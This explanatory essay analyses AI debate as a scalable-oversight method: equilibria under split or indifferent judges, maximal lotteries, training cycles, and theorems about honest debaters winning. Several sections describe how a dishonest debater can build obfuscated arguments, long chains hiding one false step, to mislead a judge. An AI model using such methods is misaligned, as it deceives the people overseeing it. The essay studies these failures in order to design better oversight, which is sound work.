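Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from the version they started with, which removes some of this luck. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes such a penalty in a method closely related to debate. If the judge is indifferent, the penalty is the only part of the reward that a debater can influence, so its best strategy is to behave as it did before training. The debate would then return the original model's initial answer, along with an argument for it.

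### When debaters choose their answers

So far Alice has had to say "cat" and Bob "dog", but the basic rules let them choose their answers. We can solve this larger game by replacing everything that happens after the answers with its value. With Carol, "cat" beats "dog" with probability 0.65. If both debaters give the same answer, each has an even chance of winning, assuming the rules treat them alike.

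Both debaters should then say "cat". If Alice says "cat", Bob wins 35% of the time by saying "dog" and 50% of the time by agreeing with her. Because the debaters choose their answers, a user who reads only the answers gets "cat" every time and doesn't see the split in Carol's verdicts. With assigned sides, those verdicts were split 65 to 35, so someone who looked at many of them could have noticed that the matter was not clear-cut. With Dan as the judge, both debaters would say "dog" every time.

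*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a 51% majority is enough for optimal play to settle on an answer in Nash learning from human feedback. In this training method, two language models answer the same question, and each tries to give the answer that people would prefer. Debate is the same game if the judge decides as soon as the debaters have stated their answers. The arguments that normally follow can change the percentages, but the theorem applies to whatever percentages result.

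An answer that beats every rival more than half the time is called a Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory. Assuming that no two answers tie exactly, Liu and colleagues show that an equilibrium in which each side always gives one answer exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. When there is one, the only equilibrium is for both sides to always give it.

The reasoning for the second part starts from the game's value, which is 1/2 because the game treats both sides alike. Suppose Bob always gives the Condorcet winner. If Alice ever gives a different answer, she wins less than half the time when she does and half the time otherwise, so her overall win rate falls below 1/2. Giving the Condorcet winner every time is therefore the only strategy that guarantees her 1/2, and the same goes for Bob.

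One example has four possible answers. The fourth beats the others 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, so both debaters will always choose it, even though it loses nearly half of the comparisons.

When two strong debaters independently give the same answer, their agreement doesn't show that the answer is true. As with the coin that the judge never sees, a slight lean in the judge toward one answer is enough to make them agree, even on a question with no determinate answer.

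In practice, a 51% win rate may be too close to even to affect which answer training settles on. After 10,000 debates between the same two answers, the standard error of the win rate is about half a percentage point, so 51% is only two standard errors from a tie. With much less training on the question or on similar ones, the outcome may depend on luck, much as it does when the judge is indifferent.

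### Preferences that go in a circle

There may be no Condorcet winner. Suppose our traveller is considering Alaska, Bali and California, and the debaters can propose any of them. Alaska beats Bali because of the passport, Bali beats California because it would be more of an adventure, and California beats Alaska because it is cheaper. The table shows how often the judge picks the destination in the row over the one in the column, once the debaters have made their best arguments.

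| | Alaska | Bali | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alaska** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **Bali** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **California** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Whatever a debater always proposes, the opponent can propose something that beats it. In equilibrium both debaters randomise, and each destination must win exactly half the time against the opponent's mixture. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of proposing Alaska, Bali and California. We can write each condition in terms of how far a destination's chances are above or below 0.5:

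$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Alaska:}\quad & 0.4b - 0.1c = 0\\
\text{Bali:}\quad & -0.4a + 0.2c = 0\\
\text{California:}\quad & 0.1a - 0.2b = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

So $c = 4b$ and $a = 2b$. Since the probabilities add up to one, the debaters propose Alaska 2/7 of the time, Bali 1/7 and California 4/7.

California comes up most often even though its only victory is the narrowest of the three. It loses only to Bali, and proposing Bali is risky because Alaska beats it 90% of the time. If Alaska beat Bali only 60% of the time, Alaska's share would be 1/2 and Bali's 1/4, and California's would fall from 4/7 to 1/4, even though the judge's opinion of California had not changed. So 4/7 doesn't measure how good California is or how much the judge likes it.

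Turn order matters here too. If Alice must answer first, she says "Alaska" because it gives her a 40% chance of winning, compared with 30% for "California" and 10% for "Bali". Bob replies "California" and wins 60% of the time. Neither debater randomises or proposes Bali.

Circular preferences like the traveller's can also arise in a group whose members are each consistent. In the standard example, which Liu and colleagues repeat, a third of the group ranks the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges as a possible remedy for individual bias, but on a question of preference the vote could produce circular preferences even if no judge's own preferences are circular.

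To see how common cycles are, Liu and colleagues considered all the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three answers. About 6% of these divisions produce a cycle. Under their assumptions, if there are at least three people, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of answers $n$ grows, and the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks towards zero. For three people, that chance shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

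These results assume that people draw their rankings at random, with no answer far more popular than the rest. Real judges agree that most possible answers are bad, so the true rates are probably lower. A cycle among bad answers is also harmless. In the example with four answers, three form a cycle, but nobody proposes them because the fourth beats them all.

### Lotteries and averages

The mixture of 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7 has a name in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. It is a maximal lottery. To define one, let $M(y,y')$ be the share of people who prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$, minus the share who prefer $y'$ to $y$. A lottery $p$, which picks each answer with some fixed probability, is maximal if

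$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;y'\sim q}\big[M(y,y')\big] \ge 0 \quad\text{for every lottery } q.$$

No other lottery beats a maximal lottery on average. Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras with the idea and Fishburn with developing it systematically, and they note that von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nash learning from human feedback approximates one. In a debate with a single judge, the judge's probabilities replace the shares of people, and the mathematics stays the same.

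Ordinary training from human feedback would treat the vacation comparisons differently, because it gives each answer a single score and trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in an idealised version, the scores rank answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative. On average, Alaska wins 65% of its comparisons with the other two destinations, California wins 45% and Bali wins 40%. A fully trained model would therefore always recommend Alaska, while the debaters propose it only two times in seven. This difference comes entirely from how the two methods combine the judge's opinions, which are the same in both cases.

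When a cycle is perfectly balanced, as in the example with three equal groups, all three answers have the same average score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that random variation in training will then give one answer a slightly higher score, and the model will favour it for no good reason. They argue that choosing among the three answers with equal probability would better represent the group as a whole.

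A maximal lottery makes good sense when the aim is to satisfy people who disagree. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, among methods that use only anonymous, noisy comparisons between pairs of answers, maximal lotteries have the smallest worst-case loss of total satisfaction, apart from lower-order terms. The theorem assumes that the comparisons reflect how much each answer would benefit each person. It gives no reason to think that the lottery picks true answers, and it would be strange to answer a factual question differently on different days when the asker supplied the same evidence.

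A maximal lottery depends on which answers the rules allow. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact duplicate of an answer does not change the lottery, but adding a near-duplicate can, however similar the two are. This could matter in debates, where "Alaska" and "Alaska in June" might count as separate answers.

### Why training can go round in circles

An equilibrium mixture exists in theory, but training may not reach it. Suppose both debaters currently propose Alaska. Each would win more often by proposing California, so training pushes them towards it. Once both propose California, Bali does better, and once both propose Bali, Alaska does. The debaters may cycle through these three proposals for as long as training lasts.

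Each debater improves against an opponent that is also changing. Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating other players as part of a fixed environment is correct only if their strategies do not change. During self-play, the best reply at one point in training may be a bad one later.

The debate about the photo is simple enough for us to follow the motion exactly. Let $x$ be the probability that Alice cites genes and $y$ the probability that Bob mentions looks. The four cells of Carol's table combine into

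$$P(x,y) = 0.65 + 0.8\left(x-\tfrac12\right)\left(y-\tfrac38\right).$$

If each debater continuously adjusts its own probability in the direction that improves its chances, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.8\left(y-\tfrac38\right), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -0.8\left(x-\tfrac12\right).$$

These equations describe motion in a circle around the equilibrium $(1/2,\,3/8)$. Alice's adjustments change the squared distance from the equilibrium at a rate of $1.6(x-\tfrac12)(y-\tfrac38)$, and Bob's change it at the opposite rate, so the distance stays constant. If Alice starts by citing genes 80% of the time and Bob starts at 3/8, her probability will swing between 80% and 20% forever. Real training moves in discrete steps, and the simplest kind of step makes the path spiral outward.

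But the average over a full lap is exactly 1/2 for Alice and 3/8 for Bob. Carol's verdicts also average 65% for "cat", and on this circle they stay between 61% and 69%, so the same debater remains more likely to win even as the arguments keep changing.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves a similar result for a broad family of learning rules. In a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every option, the strategies keep returning close to where they started and do not converge. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games* compares this to a physical system that conserves energy, because the strategies' total distance from the equilibrium stays constant.

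The average can converge because the usual argument for it never requires the players to settle down. It relies on regret, which is how much more a player would have won by sticking to the best single plan, chosen with hindsight. Suppose Alice and Bob have debated many times, with average strategies $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, and Alice has won a fraction $w$ of the debates. If neither has an average regret above some small number $\varepsilon$, then

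$$\max_x P(x,\bar{y}) \le w+\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_y P(\bar{x},y) \ge w-\varepsilon.$$

The maximum on the left is at least the value of the game $v$, and the minimum on the right is at most $v$. So $w$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $v$, and Alice's average strategy guarantees her at least $v-2\varepsilon$. As regret shrinks, the average strategies approach an equilibrium, even if the debaters' strategies keep changing from one debate to the next.

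Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to debate in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*. The difficulty is the number of possible statements, which they put at $N = 2^n$, with $n$ in the hundreds or thousands. They describe a method whose total regret after $T$ debates grows only as $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, if the debater can always find the best reply to a slightly randomised record of past play. For $n = 1000$, ignoring constant factors, reducing the average regret to 0.01 would take about seven million debates on one question. A language model can carry over what it learns from other questions, so it may need far fewer, but the guarantee doesn't cover that.

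### Which version of the debater the user gets

*GARIP* (2026) points out that people who train large networks through self-play keep the last network, so developers don't usually release an average. In the vacation example, the last network may propose Alaska, Bali or California depending on when training stopped, and a user who sees only that network can't tell that another week of training would have changed the recommendation.

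The simplest remedy is to save many versions during training and pick one at random for each question, which approximates the average. Irving and colleagues note that a related method, training against a pool of opponents from different stages, sometimes prevents cycles but isn't guaranteed to.

Changing how the debaters learn can also make the final version converge. In optimistic methods, each player responds to the opponent's predicted next strategy as well as its current one. According to *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026), these methods converge quickly when the players know exactly how a change of strategy would affect their payoffs. Players who see only the results of the moves they try must estimate this effect and keep exploring. Debaters are in this position because they learn only who won each debate.

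*GARIP* pulls each player towards a running average of its own past strategies. It shows that the final strategies converge if they start near the equilibrium. Pulling the players towards a fixed model also stops the circling, but they then settle on a somewhat different equilibrium unless the developer gradually reduces the pull to zero. The fixed model's tendencies would therefore influence which vacation the debaters recommend.

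Convergence would be useful because it would make the result reproducible. Debaters from two training runs that both converged would propose California equally often. But each user would still receive a single answer drawn from the mixture, and the mixture would still depend on the judge.

The table lists the cases in this section and what fixes the result in each one.

| Case | What the debate settles on | What fixes it |
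|---|---|---|
| Assigned sides, simultaneous statements | "Cat" wins 65% of debates with Carol and 35% with Dan | The judge function and the permitted statements |
| Assigned sides, one debater hears the other first | With Carol, "cat" wins 50% if Alice opens and 80% if Bob opens | The same, plus turn order |
| The judge follows the last speaker | The last speaker wins, whatever anyone says | Turn order |
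| The judge is indifferent | Any behaviour is an equilibrium | Chance in training, or the original model's habits if training penalises change |
| Free choice, one answer beats every rival | Both debaters always give that answer, even if it leads by only 51% to 49% | Which answer the judge leans towards, however slightly |
| Free choice, circular preferences, simultaneous answers | Alaska 2/7, Bali 1/7, California 4/7 | The sizes of the judge's leanings |
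| Free choice, circular preferences, Alice answers first | Alice says Alaska, Bob says California, and California wins 60% | The judge's leanings and turn order |
| Circular preferences, and training that never settles | Whatever the last version of the debater happens to propose | Where training started and when it stopped |

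## Telling a missing answer from a hidden flaw

Two debaters can argue about the ambiguous animal indefinitely without finding a mistake, because neither has made one. A debate can also stall on a question that has a correct answer, when one side relies on an obfuscated argument, an argument for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can locate. The judge sees a stalemate in both cases, but the remedies differ, so it helps to know which problem has occurred.

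### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano ran into obfuscated arguments in 2020 while testing debate on people. Debaters who knew physics argued about physics problems before judges who didn't. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules. This dealt with several tricks, such as dodging questions, but they had no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater built a long argument that had to contain an error somewhere, and the honest debater, who knew that the conclusion was false, could not say where.

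Barnes and Christiano's recipe for such arguments is quite general. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends both steps in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer easily. They wrote out examples about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaws except by checking every step.

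A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. The researchers began writing out two honest arguments for comparison, and these had already reached 20 to 30 steps with much of the work still to do. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

This evidence is only suggestive. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes said the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can do this. They had written a number of such arguments and "eyeballed them", without systematically asking other experts to look for the flaws. Buhl and colleagues still treat obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to match the result of a complete examination.

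### Is RSA-2048 prime?

Barnes and Christiano also use a mathematical example, RSA-2048, which is a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but finding the primes is so hard that much of the internet's encryption depends on nobody being able to factor numbers of this size. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had succeeded. The cryptography paper that Anthropic then published did not concern RSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026).

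Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime and Bob says that it isn't. Alice picks a number $X$ and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$.
2. Apart from itself, it has no prime factor of $X$ or above.

Both debaters know that at least one claim is false. If Alice has chosen $X$ well, Bob can't tell which. If he always could, he could find a factor in about a thousand rounds by repeatedly halving the range.

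Bob argues that a standard test shows the number isn't prime, and he gives a proof that the test is reliable. Alice replies that one step of his proof must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. Each debater now accuses the other of an error that neither can point to. If the judge checks steps at random, Bob's always hold up, and Alice's fail only in the very rare case where the check lands on a factor.

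Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work. Bob can explain that an error in a fairly short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number, so Alice's failure to find an error counts in his favour. In other fields he may have no such explanation. Barnes told Filan that an odd approach to a mechanics problem might look fishy to someone who knows the subject. In quantum physics, Barnes said, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

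### One false claim in a thousand

A second construction, from formal logic, lets us count how many checks it takes to find the flaw. Alice wants to defend a false claim $F$. She picks another claim, $A$, that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts:

- (1) $A$
- (2) If $A$, then $F$

Together these imply $F$. An "if-then" claim of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of Alice's two claims is false: (1) if $A$ is false, and (2) if $A$ is true. She then supports each of them in the same way, using two more fifty-fifty claims, $B$ and $C$:

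- (1.1) If $B$, then $A$
- (1.2) If (1.1), then $A$
- (2.1) If $C$, then (2)
- (2.2) If (2.1), then (2)

Exactly one of these four sub-claims is false.

| The facts | The only false sub-claim |
|---|---|
| $A$ is false, $B$ is true | (1.1) |
| $A$ is false, $B$ is false | (1.2) |
| $A$ is true, $C$ is true | (2.1) |
| $A$ is true, $C$ is false | (2.2) |

If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are independent, each row has a probability of 1/4. Every further split doubles the number of sub-claims and halves the chance that a given one is false. After ten splits, only one of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sub-claims is false.

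A judge who checks them in random order, without repeats, is equally likely to find the false one at any point from the first check to the last. The average is

$$\frac{1 + 1{,}024}{2} = 512.5 \text{ checks.}$$

Ten checks have less than a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and a 90% chance requires 922 checks. At depth twenty, finding the flaw takes more than half a million checks on average.

If Bob knew where the flaw was, he could choose the half that contained it at each of the ten splits, and the judge would need to check only one claim. The debate about counting primes works this way because the debaters know the counts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that Bob can do no better than guess at random against an obfuscated argument.

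Checks that find no error don't reassure the judge much either. Suppose the judge initially thinks Alice's argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false claim among the 1,024. After 100 such checks, the probability of a flaw has fallen only from 50% to 47%.

A model can still check an argument of this size in full, but it may not be able to check a much larger one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which arguments that a small error could overturn tend to lose, though the rules also reject some true conclusions.

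### Two sound arguments

An indeterminate question can lead to the same stalemate without anyone making an error. In an example from the University of Hong Kong's *Verbal disputes*, two teachers use different but equally legitimate definitions of "the best student". Cindy is best by one definition and Betty by the other. Suppose the definitions and marks are as follows.

| | Average mark (best student on Alice's definition) | Improvement since last year (best student on Bob's definition) |
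|---|---|---|
| Cindy | 92 | 2 |
| Betty | 85 | 25 |

Alice argues that the best student is the one with the highest marks, so Cindy is the best. Bob argues that the best student is the one who has improved most, so Betty is the best. They agree on all the numbers, and each conclusion follows from its premises. If nothing about the school or the purpose of the question favours one definition, both arguments start from admissible premises.

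RSA-2048 can't be both prime and not prime, so at least one of the arguments about it contains a false step. Writing out that whole debate, if anyone could do it, would expose the false step. But Cindy can have the highest marks while Betty has improved the most, so writing out the whole debate about the students wouldn't expose one.

What the debaters know also differs between the two debates, though the judge can't observe it. Both debaters know that Alice is wrong about RSA-2048, whereas in the debate about the students, they may both know that the question has no determinate answer.

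### Four tests

A wrong diagnosis can make disagreement worse, at least when people rate things in groups. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked people to rate how similar two words were or how toxic an online comment was. They distinguished ambiguity, where individual raters were unsure, from disagreement, where raters differed from one another. In the most ambiguous tenth of cases, adding context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% and 25.7% in the two tasks. But disagreement rose by 2.06% and 3.54% when they added context to every item.

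For a stalled debate, a designer can try four tests.

| Test | Result that suggests a hidden flaw | Result that suggests a missing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the dispute down | It ends in a step that someone could check | It ends in a definition or a weighting |
| Give the debaters more computation | One of them finds a specific error | The arguments get longer or more persuasive, but no error turns up |
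| Swap sides | A debater exposes an error in the argument it used to defend | Each debater adopts the other's definition |
| Fix the definition and rerun | The dispute continues under each definition | The dispute ends, and different definitions give different answers |

We can try them on the debate about the students and on a debate about RSA-896, a smaller number of the same kind as RSA-2048. Suppose that in August 2026 Alice had claimed that RSA-896 was prime, again by saying that it had no factor below some $X$ and none above it.

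Alice can split her ranges until each contains a single number, and the judge can then check whether that number divides RSA-896. But Bob doesn't know which range to choose. The dispute about the students, by contrast, ends when Alice says that marks matter more than improvement and Bob denies it, which leaves the judge with nothing to check.

It can be hard to tell that a dispute has ended in a definition. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, recommends banning the disputed word and asking whether the two sides can still state a disagreement. In an example from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to keep the tree between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. Without the words "go round", they find they agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment. Alice and Bob would likewise have nothing left to dispute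 without the word "best", unless they disagreed about something else, such as which student the prize would help more.

**More computation.** In September 2026 the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored RSA-896 with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026). With the same resources, Bob could have named a factor, and Alice would have lost after one division. Extra computation would not have helped Alice, because Bob's proof contains no error.

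A comment under the 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests testing whether the answer flips when the other debater gets more resources. On an indeterminate question, it might flip every time only because the better-equipped debater writes more persuasively. The designer should therefore look for a specific error, not just a change of winner. No amount of computation would reveal an error in the case for either Cindy or Betty.

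One test is to have the debaters swap sides. Once Alice has to attack the argument she previously defended, she gains by revealing any error she had noticed and kept quiet about. She can't reveal an error for RSA-896 because she doesn't know the factors either, so the test is inconclusive there. In the debate about the students, Alice now says that improvement matters most and Bob says that marks do.

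This is the weakest of the four tests. If Cindy wins no matter which debater defends her, we can rule out a difference in the debaters' skill as the reason, but the judge may just prefer marks, as Carol preferred genes in the debate about the animal.

**Fixing the definition.** Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with two new ones. If "best₁" means "has the highest marks" and "best₂" means "has improved the most", both debaters will agree that Cindy is best₁ and Betty is best₂. The dispute about RSA-896 would continue, because Alice and Bob already mean the same thing by "prime".

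Where people disagree about weights, a designer can rerun the debate with several. Suppose a student's score counts marks with weight $w$ and improvement with weight $1-w$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Cindy:}\quad & 92w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 90w\\
\text{Betty:}\quad & 85w + 25(1-w) = 25 + 60w
\end{aligned}
$$

Cindy is ahead if $w$ is more than 23/30, or about 77%. If reasonable teachers could choose either 70% or 80%, the question has no determinate answer. If none of them would go above 60%, the answer is Betty, even though they disagree on the exact weight.

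If the school still has only one prize to give, it can choose a definition of "best student", but it would be deciding what to reward rather than discovering who was already the best.

### How the tests can mislead

A debater can disguise a flaw as a dispute over definitions. In one of the physics debates, about what happens to the water level when icebergs melt, a debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice and an air bubble inside it, which affected a step about how much of the iceberg was under water. The water level after melting is the same however we define "iceberg", but a judge who noticed the two meanings might conclude that the answer depended on the definition. If the debater has to use one meaning throughout, the argument fails with either one, and the honest answer still stands. Cross-examining a saved copy of the debater is one way to hold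 the debater to one meaning.

A debater can even more easily claim a hidden flaw where there is only a difference in values. Bob can say that the case for Cindy contains an error too subtle for him to find, and his failure to find one doesn't refute him. The judge can ask what finding the error would involve. For RSA-896, Bob can answer that someone would find a smaller number, other than 1, that divides it. If all he can say about Cindy is that people would come to care less about marks, he has described a change in their priorities rather than an error.

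*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a more active test. Bob multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently gives a wrong answer, Bob can reveal the primes to show that Alice can't do what her argument requires. A commenter objected that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against Alice if Bob's problem and the original were known to be similarly difficult, but that nobody had worked out how to make that condition precise. For some other problems, Bob can't construct an example with a secret answer.

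More computation may also fail to expose a real flaw. A search for the factors of a large number can run for a long time without visible progress, so doubling the computation available for factoring RSA-2048 might change nothing. Chalmers mentions an even harder question, whether the number of odd digits among the first $10^{100}$ digits of pi is odd or even. It has a determinate answer, although no computer could write out that many digits.

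Fixing the definition is an unreliable test for basic moral terms. Suppose a Kantian and a consequentialist agree on everything about an act except whether it is right. If we ban "right", they can still disagree about whether people ought to do it. If we also ban "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement. By the usual test, the dispute would then be merely verbal, but Chalmers says they have only run out of words. He calls such disputes "bedrock" and thinks they are rare, though disputes about consciousness and existence may also qualify. On moral questions, the test would therefore suggest a missing answer even if moral realism were true.

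Some factual disputes also end at premises that neither side will give up. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post argued that wrong beliefs come in sets, so a person can defend one with the others. Such a dispute may end at a basic assumption about the world that looks like a choice of definition but is false.

A language model used to run the tests may also choose one meaning of an ambiguous term without saying so. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge, Newsom, who asked a model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The question presupposes one correct meaning, but the word has several plausible ones. If a model chose one meaning of "best student" in this way, it would report that Cindy had won on the facts, and the designer would not learn that the definition was in dispute.

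### Questions with both problems

A question can lack a determinate answer and also involve an obfuscated argument. For example, there may be no determinate answer to whether an immigration policy that raises incomes is better than one that reunites more families, and the claim about incomes may also rest on a long economic forecast with an error that neither debater can find.

It makes sense to choose the standard first. If only families count, nobody needs to check the forecast for errors, because it is irrelevant. If only incomes count, the dispute over the forecast continues, and more computation might reveal the error. The debaters would then know which policy raises incomes more, but they would still have no fact that settles how much incomes matter.

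Finding the error could still settle the whole question. The corrected forecast might show that the policy reuniting more families also raises incomes more. That policy would then be better by both standards, and the debaters would not need to agree on how to weigh one standard against the other.

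## What the theorems guarantee when human judgment is split

Several theorems guarantee that honest debaters win under certain rules. Each theorem must first define the correct answer, and in most of them human judgments determine it. A designer therefore needs to know what these theorems guarantee when those judgments are divided.

### A formula over the judge's own verdicts

To prove the 2018 theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$, which reads the question $q$ and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Suppose Alice argues for "yes" with a statement $x$, and Bob argues for "no" with a reply $y$. If both play optimally, "yes" wins exactly when

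$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which means that Alice has a statement to which Bob has no successful reply. Longer debates add more alternating steps of the same kind.

The theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long it takes. For every such problem, there is a fast judge and a reasonable number of rounds for which optimal play gives the correct answer. The proof is short because every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula like the one above, and the debaters play out that formula.

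The theorem starts with a problem that has correct answers and a judge chosen to fit it. A debate designer has to start with a human judge and a question instead. The formula still has a truth value, because $H$ always outputs 1 or 0, but that value may not match anything outside the judge.

We can see this with the animal that is genetically a cat but looks and behaves like a dog. Suppose Carol and Dan now always say "cat" in the cases where they used to say it at least half the time.

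| | Carol, if Bob mentions looks | Carol, if Bob mentions behaviour | Dan, if Bob mentions looks | Dan, if Bob mentions behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: "It has a cat's genes" | cat | cat | cat | dog |
| Alice: "Some cats behave like dogs" | dog | cat | dog | cat |

When Carol is the judge, Alice wins by citing genes, whatever Bob says, so the formula makes "cat" correct. When Dan is the judge, Bob has a winning reply to each of Alice's statements, so "cat" is incorrect. But if Bob has to speak first, Alice has a winning reply to each of his statements, and "cat" becomes correct for Dan too. Optimal play always gives the "correct" answer, but only because the formula changes with the judge and the turn order.

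*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) rules out judges like Dan. It calls a judge valid if each question has exactly one answer that the first speaker can defend against every reply, and it defines that answer as the truth. Dan isn't valid, because whoever speaks first loses. Carol is valid on this question, since only "cat" can survive every reply, but still no fact makes "cat" the right word for the animal.

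Lechner and colleagues also study debaters who have to learn the judge function from verdicts. For any number $d$ above 1, they construct a problem on which the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if the judge is consistent. If the judge gets $k$ rounds wrong, every learner may make a number of mistakes proportional to $d \times k$. An indeterminate question could easily cause such errors, because a judge might give opposite verdicts on the same transcript on different days, and at most one of them can match a fixed judge function. Including indeterminate questions in training might therefore make the debaters worse at questions that have answers.

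### An answer supplied in advance

Kovařík and Carey don't define truth through the judge. Their function $\tau$, which measures how far an answer is from the truth, is part of the model from the start. To find out when optimal play reaches the truth, they use a simplified game called feature debate:

- The world is a list of features, and the correct answer is a number $f$ between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them.
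- Each debater states an answer and then reveals $N$ features. They can't lie about features.
- The judge starts with reasonable expectations about the features and updates them correctly.
- A debater loses points for the distance between its answer and the judge's final belief, and gains points for its opponent's distance.

If $f$ depends on at most $N$ features, optimal play gives exactly the right answer, because either debater alone can reveal every relevant feature. With one more relevant feature, the answer can be as wrong as possible.

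Suppose the question is whether an odd number of three hidden lamps are on, and each debater may reveal two features. The judge thinks each lamp is equally likely to be on or off. Alice gives the true answer and reveals two lamps. Bob answers 1/2 and reveals something irrelevant. The third lamp could still make the number odd or even, so the judge's belief stays at 1/2 and Bob wins. Both debaters should therefore answer 1/2, even though anyone who could see all three lamps would know the true answer.

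An answer of 1/2 can be correct, because Kovařík and Carey also allow questions of the form "To what degree is this true?" If a designer decides that a man of 1.8 metres is tall to degree 1/2, then 1/2 is the correct answer. The debate about the lamps also produces 1/2, and only by consulting $f$ can we tell that the answer is wrong there and right for the man. The designer has to supply $f$, which gives every question a value, so the results don't apply if the designer can't say what would make an answer correct.

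In the model, one warning sign is an outcome that depends on who speaks first. Suppose the judge ends at 0.3 when the debater who wants a high number speaks first, and at 0.7 when that debater speaks second. Every answer from 0.3 to 0.7 is then optimal. At least one end of this range is 0.2 or more from the truth, so optimal play can be wrong by at least that much. Kovařík and Carey conclude that a debate is probably far from promoting truth if reversing the order makes a large difference. On an indeterminate question the order can matter just as much, even though the question has no true answer.

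### Two thirds, one third and the gap between them

Human judges often disagree, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) build this into their model in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and writes a plan to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgment, so following the plan twice with different raters might give different results.

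The correct answer is "yes" if the plan produces "yes" with a probability above 2/3, and "no" if that probability is below 1/3. Alice argues for "yes". She can win at least 3/5 of the time by being honest if "yes" is correct, and an honest Bob can keep her from winning more than 2/5 of the time if "no" is correct. The number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the plan, provided that small changes in the raters' opinions have only small effects on the final result. This theorem has also been checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

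Debate can handle disagreement about a single step. Alice states the probability that a rater would call a study flawed, for instance 3/4, rather than saying whether it is flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them call it flawed. How raters would respond is a matter of fact, even if "clear flaw" is vague.

The theorem guarantees nothing when the final result is split. Its definition of a correct answer requires the probability of "yes" to be above 2/3 or below 1/3 for every question. If the plan produces "yes" 52% of the time, neither answer is correct by this definition.

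We can still ask what the proof implies for such a question, because its inequalities don't depend on the thresholds until the last line. Putting in 0.52 gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Alice can guarantee at least}\quad & \left(0.52-\tfrac{1}{150}\right)\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^2 \approx 0.49,\\
\text{Bob can hold her to at most}\quad & 0.52+\tfrac{1}{150}+\tfrac{1}{25}(0.473)+\tfrac{1}{50} \approx 0.57.
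\end{aligned}
$$

The value of the game could be slightly below or above 1/2 because the judge sees only a sample of raters, which lets a debater misstate probabilities a little without much risk. Such misstatements don't affect which side is favoured when the plan produces "yes" 90% of the time, but they could at 52%.

### How repetition hides a split

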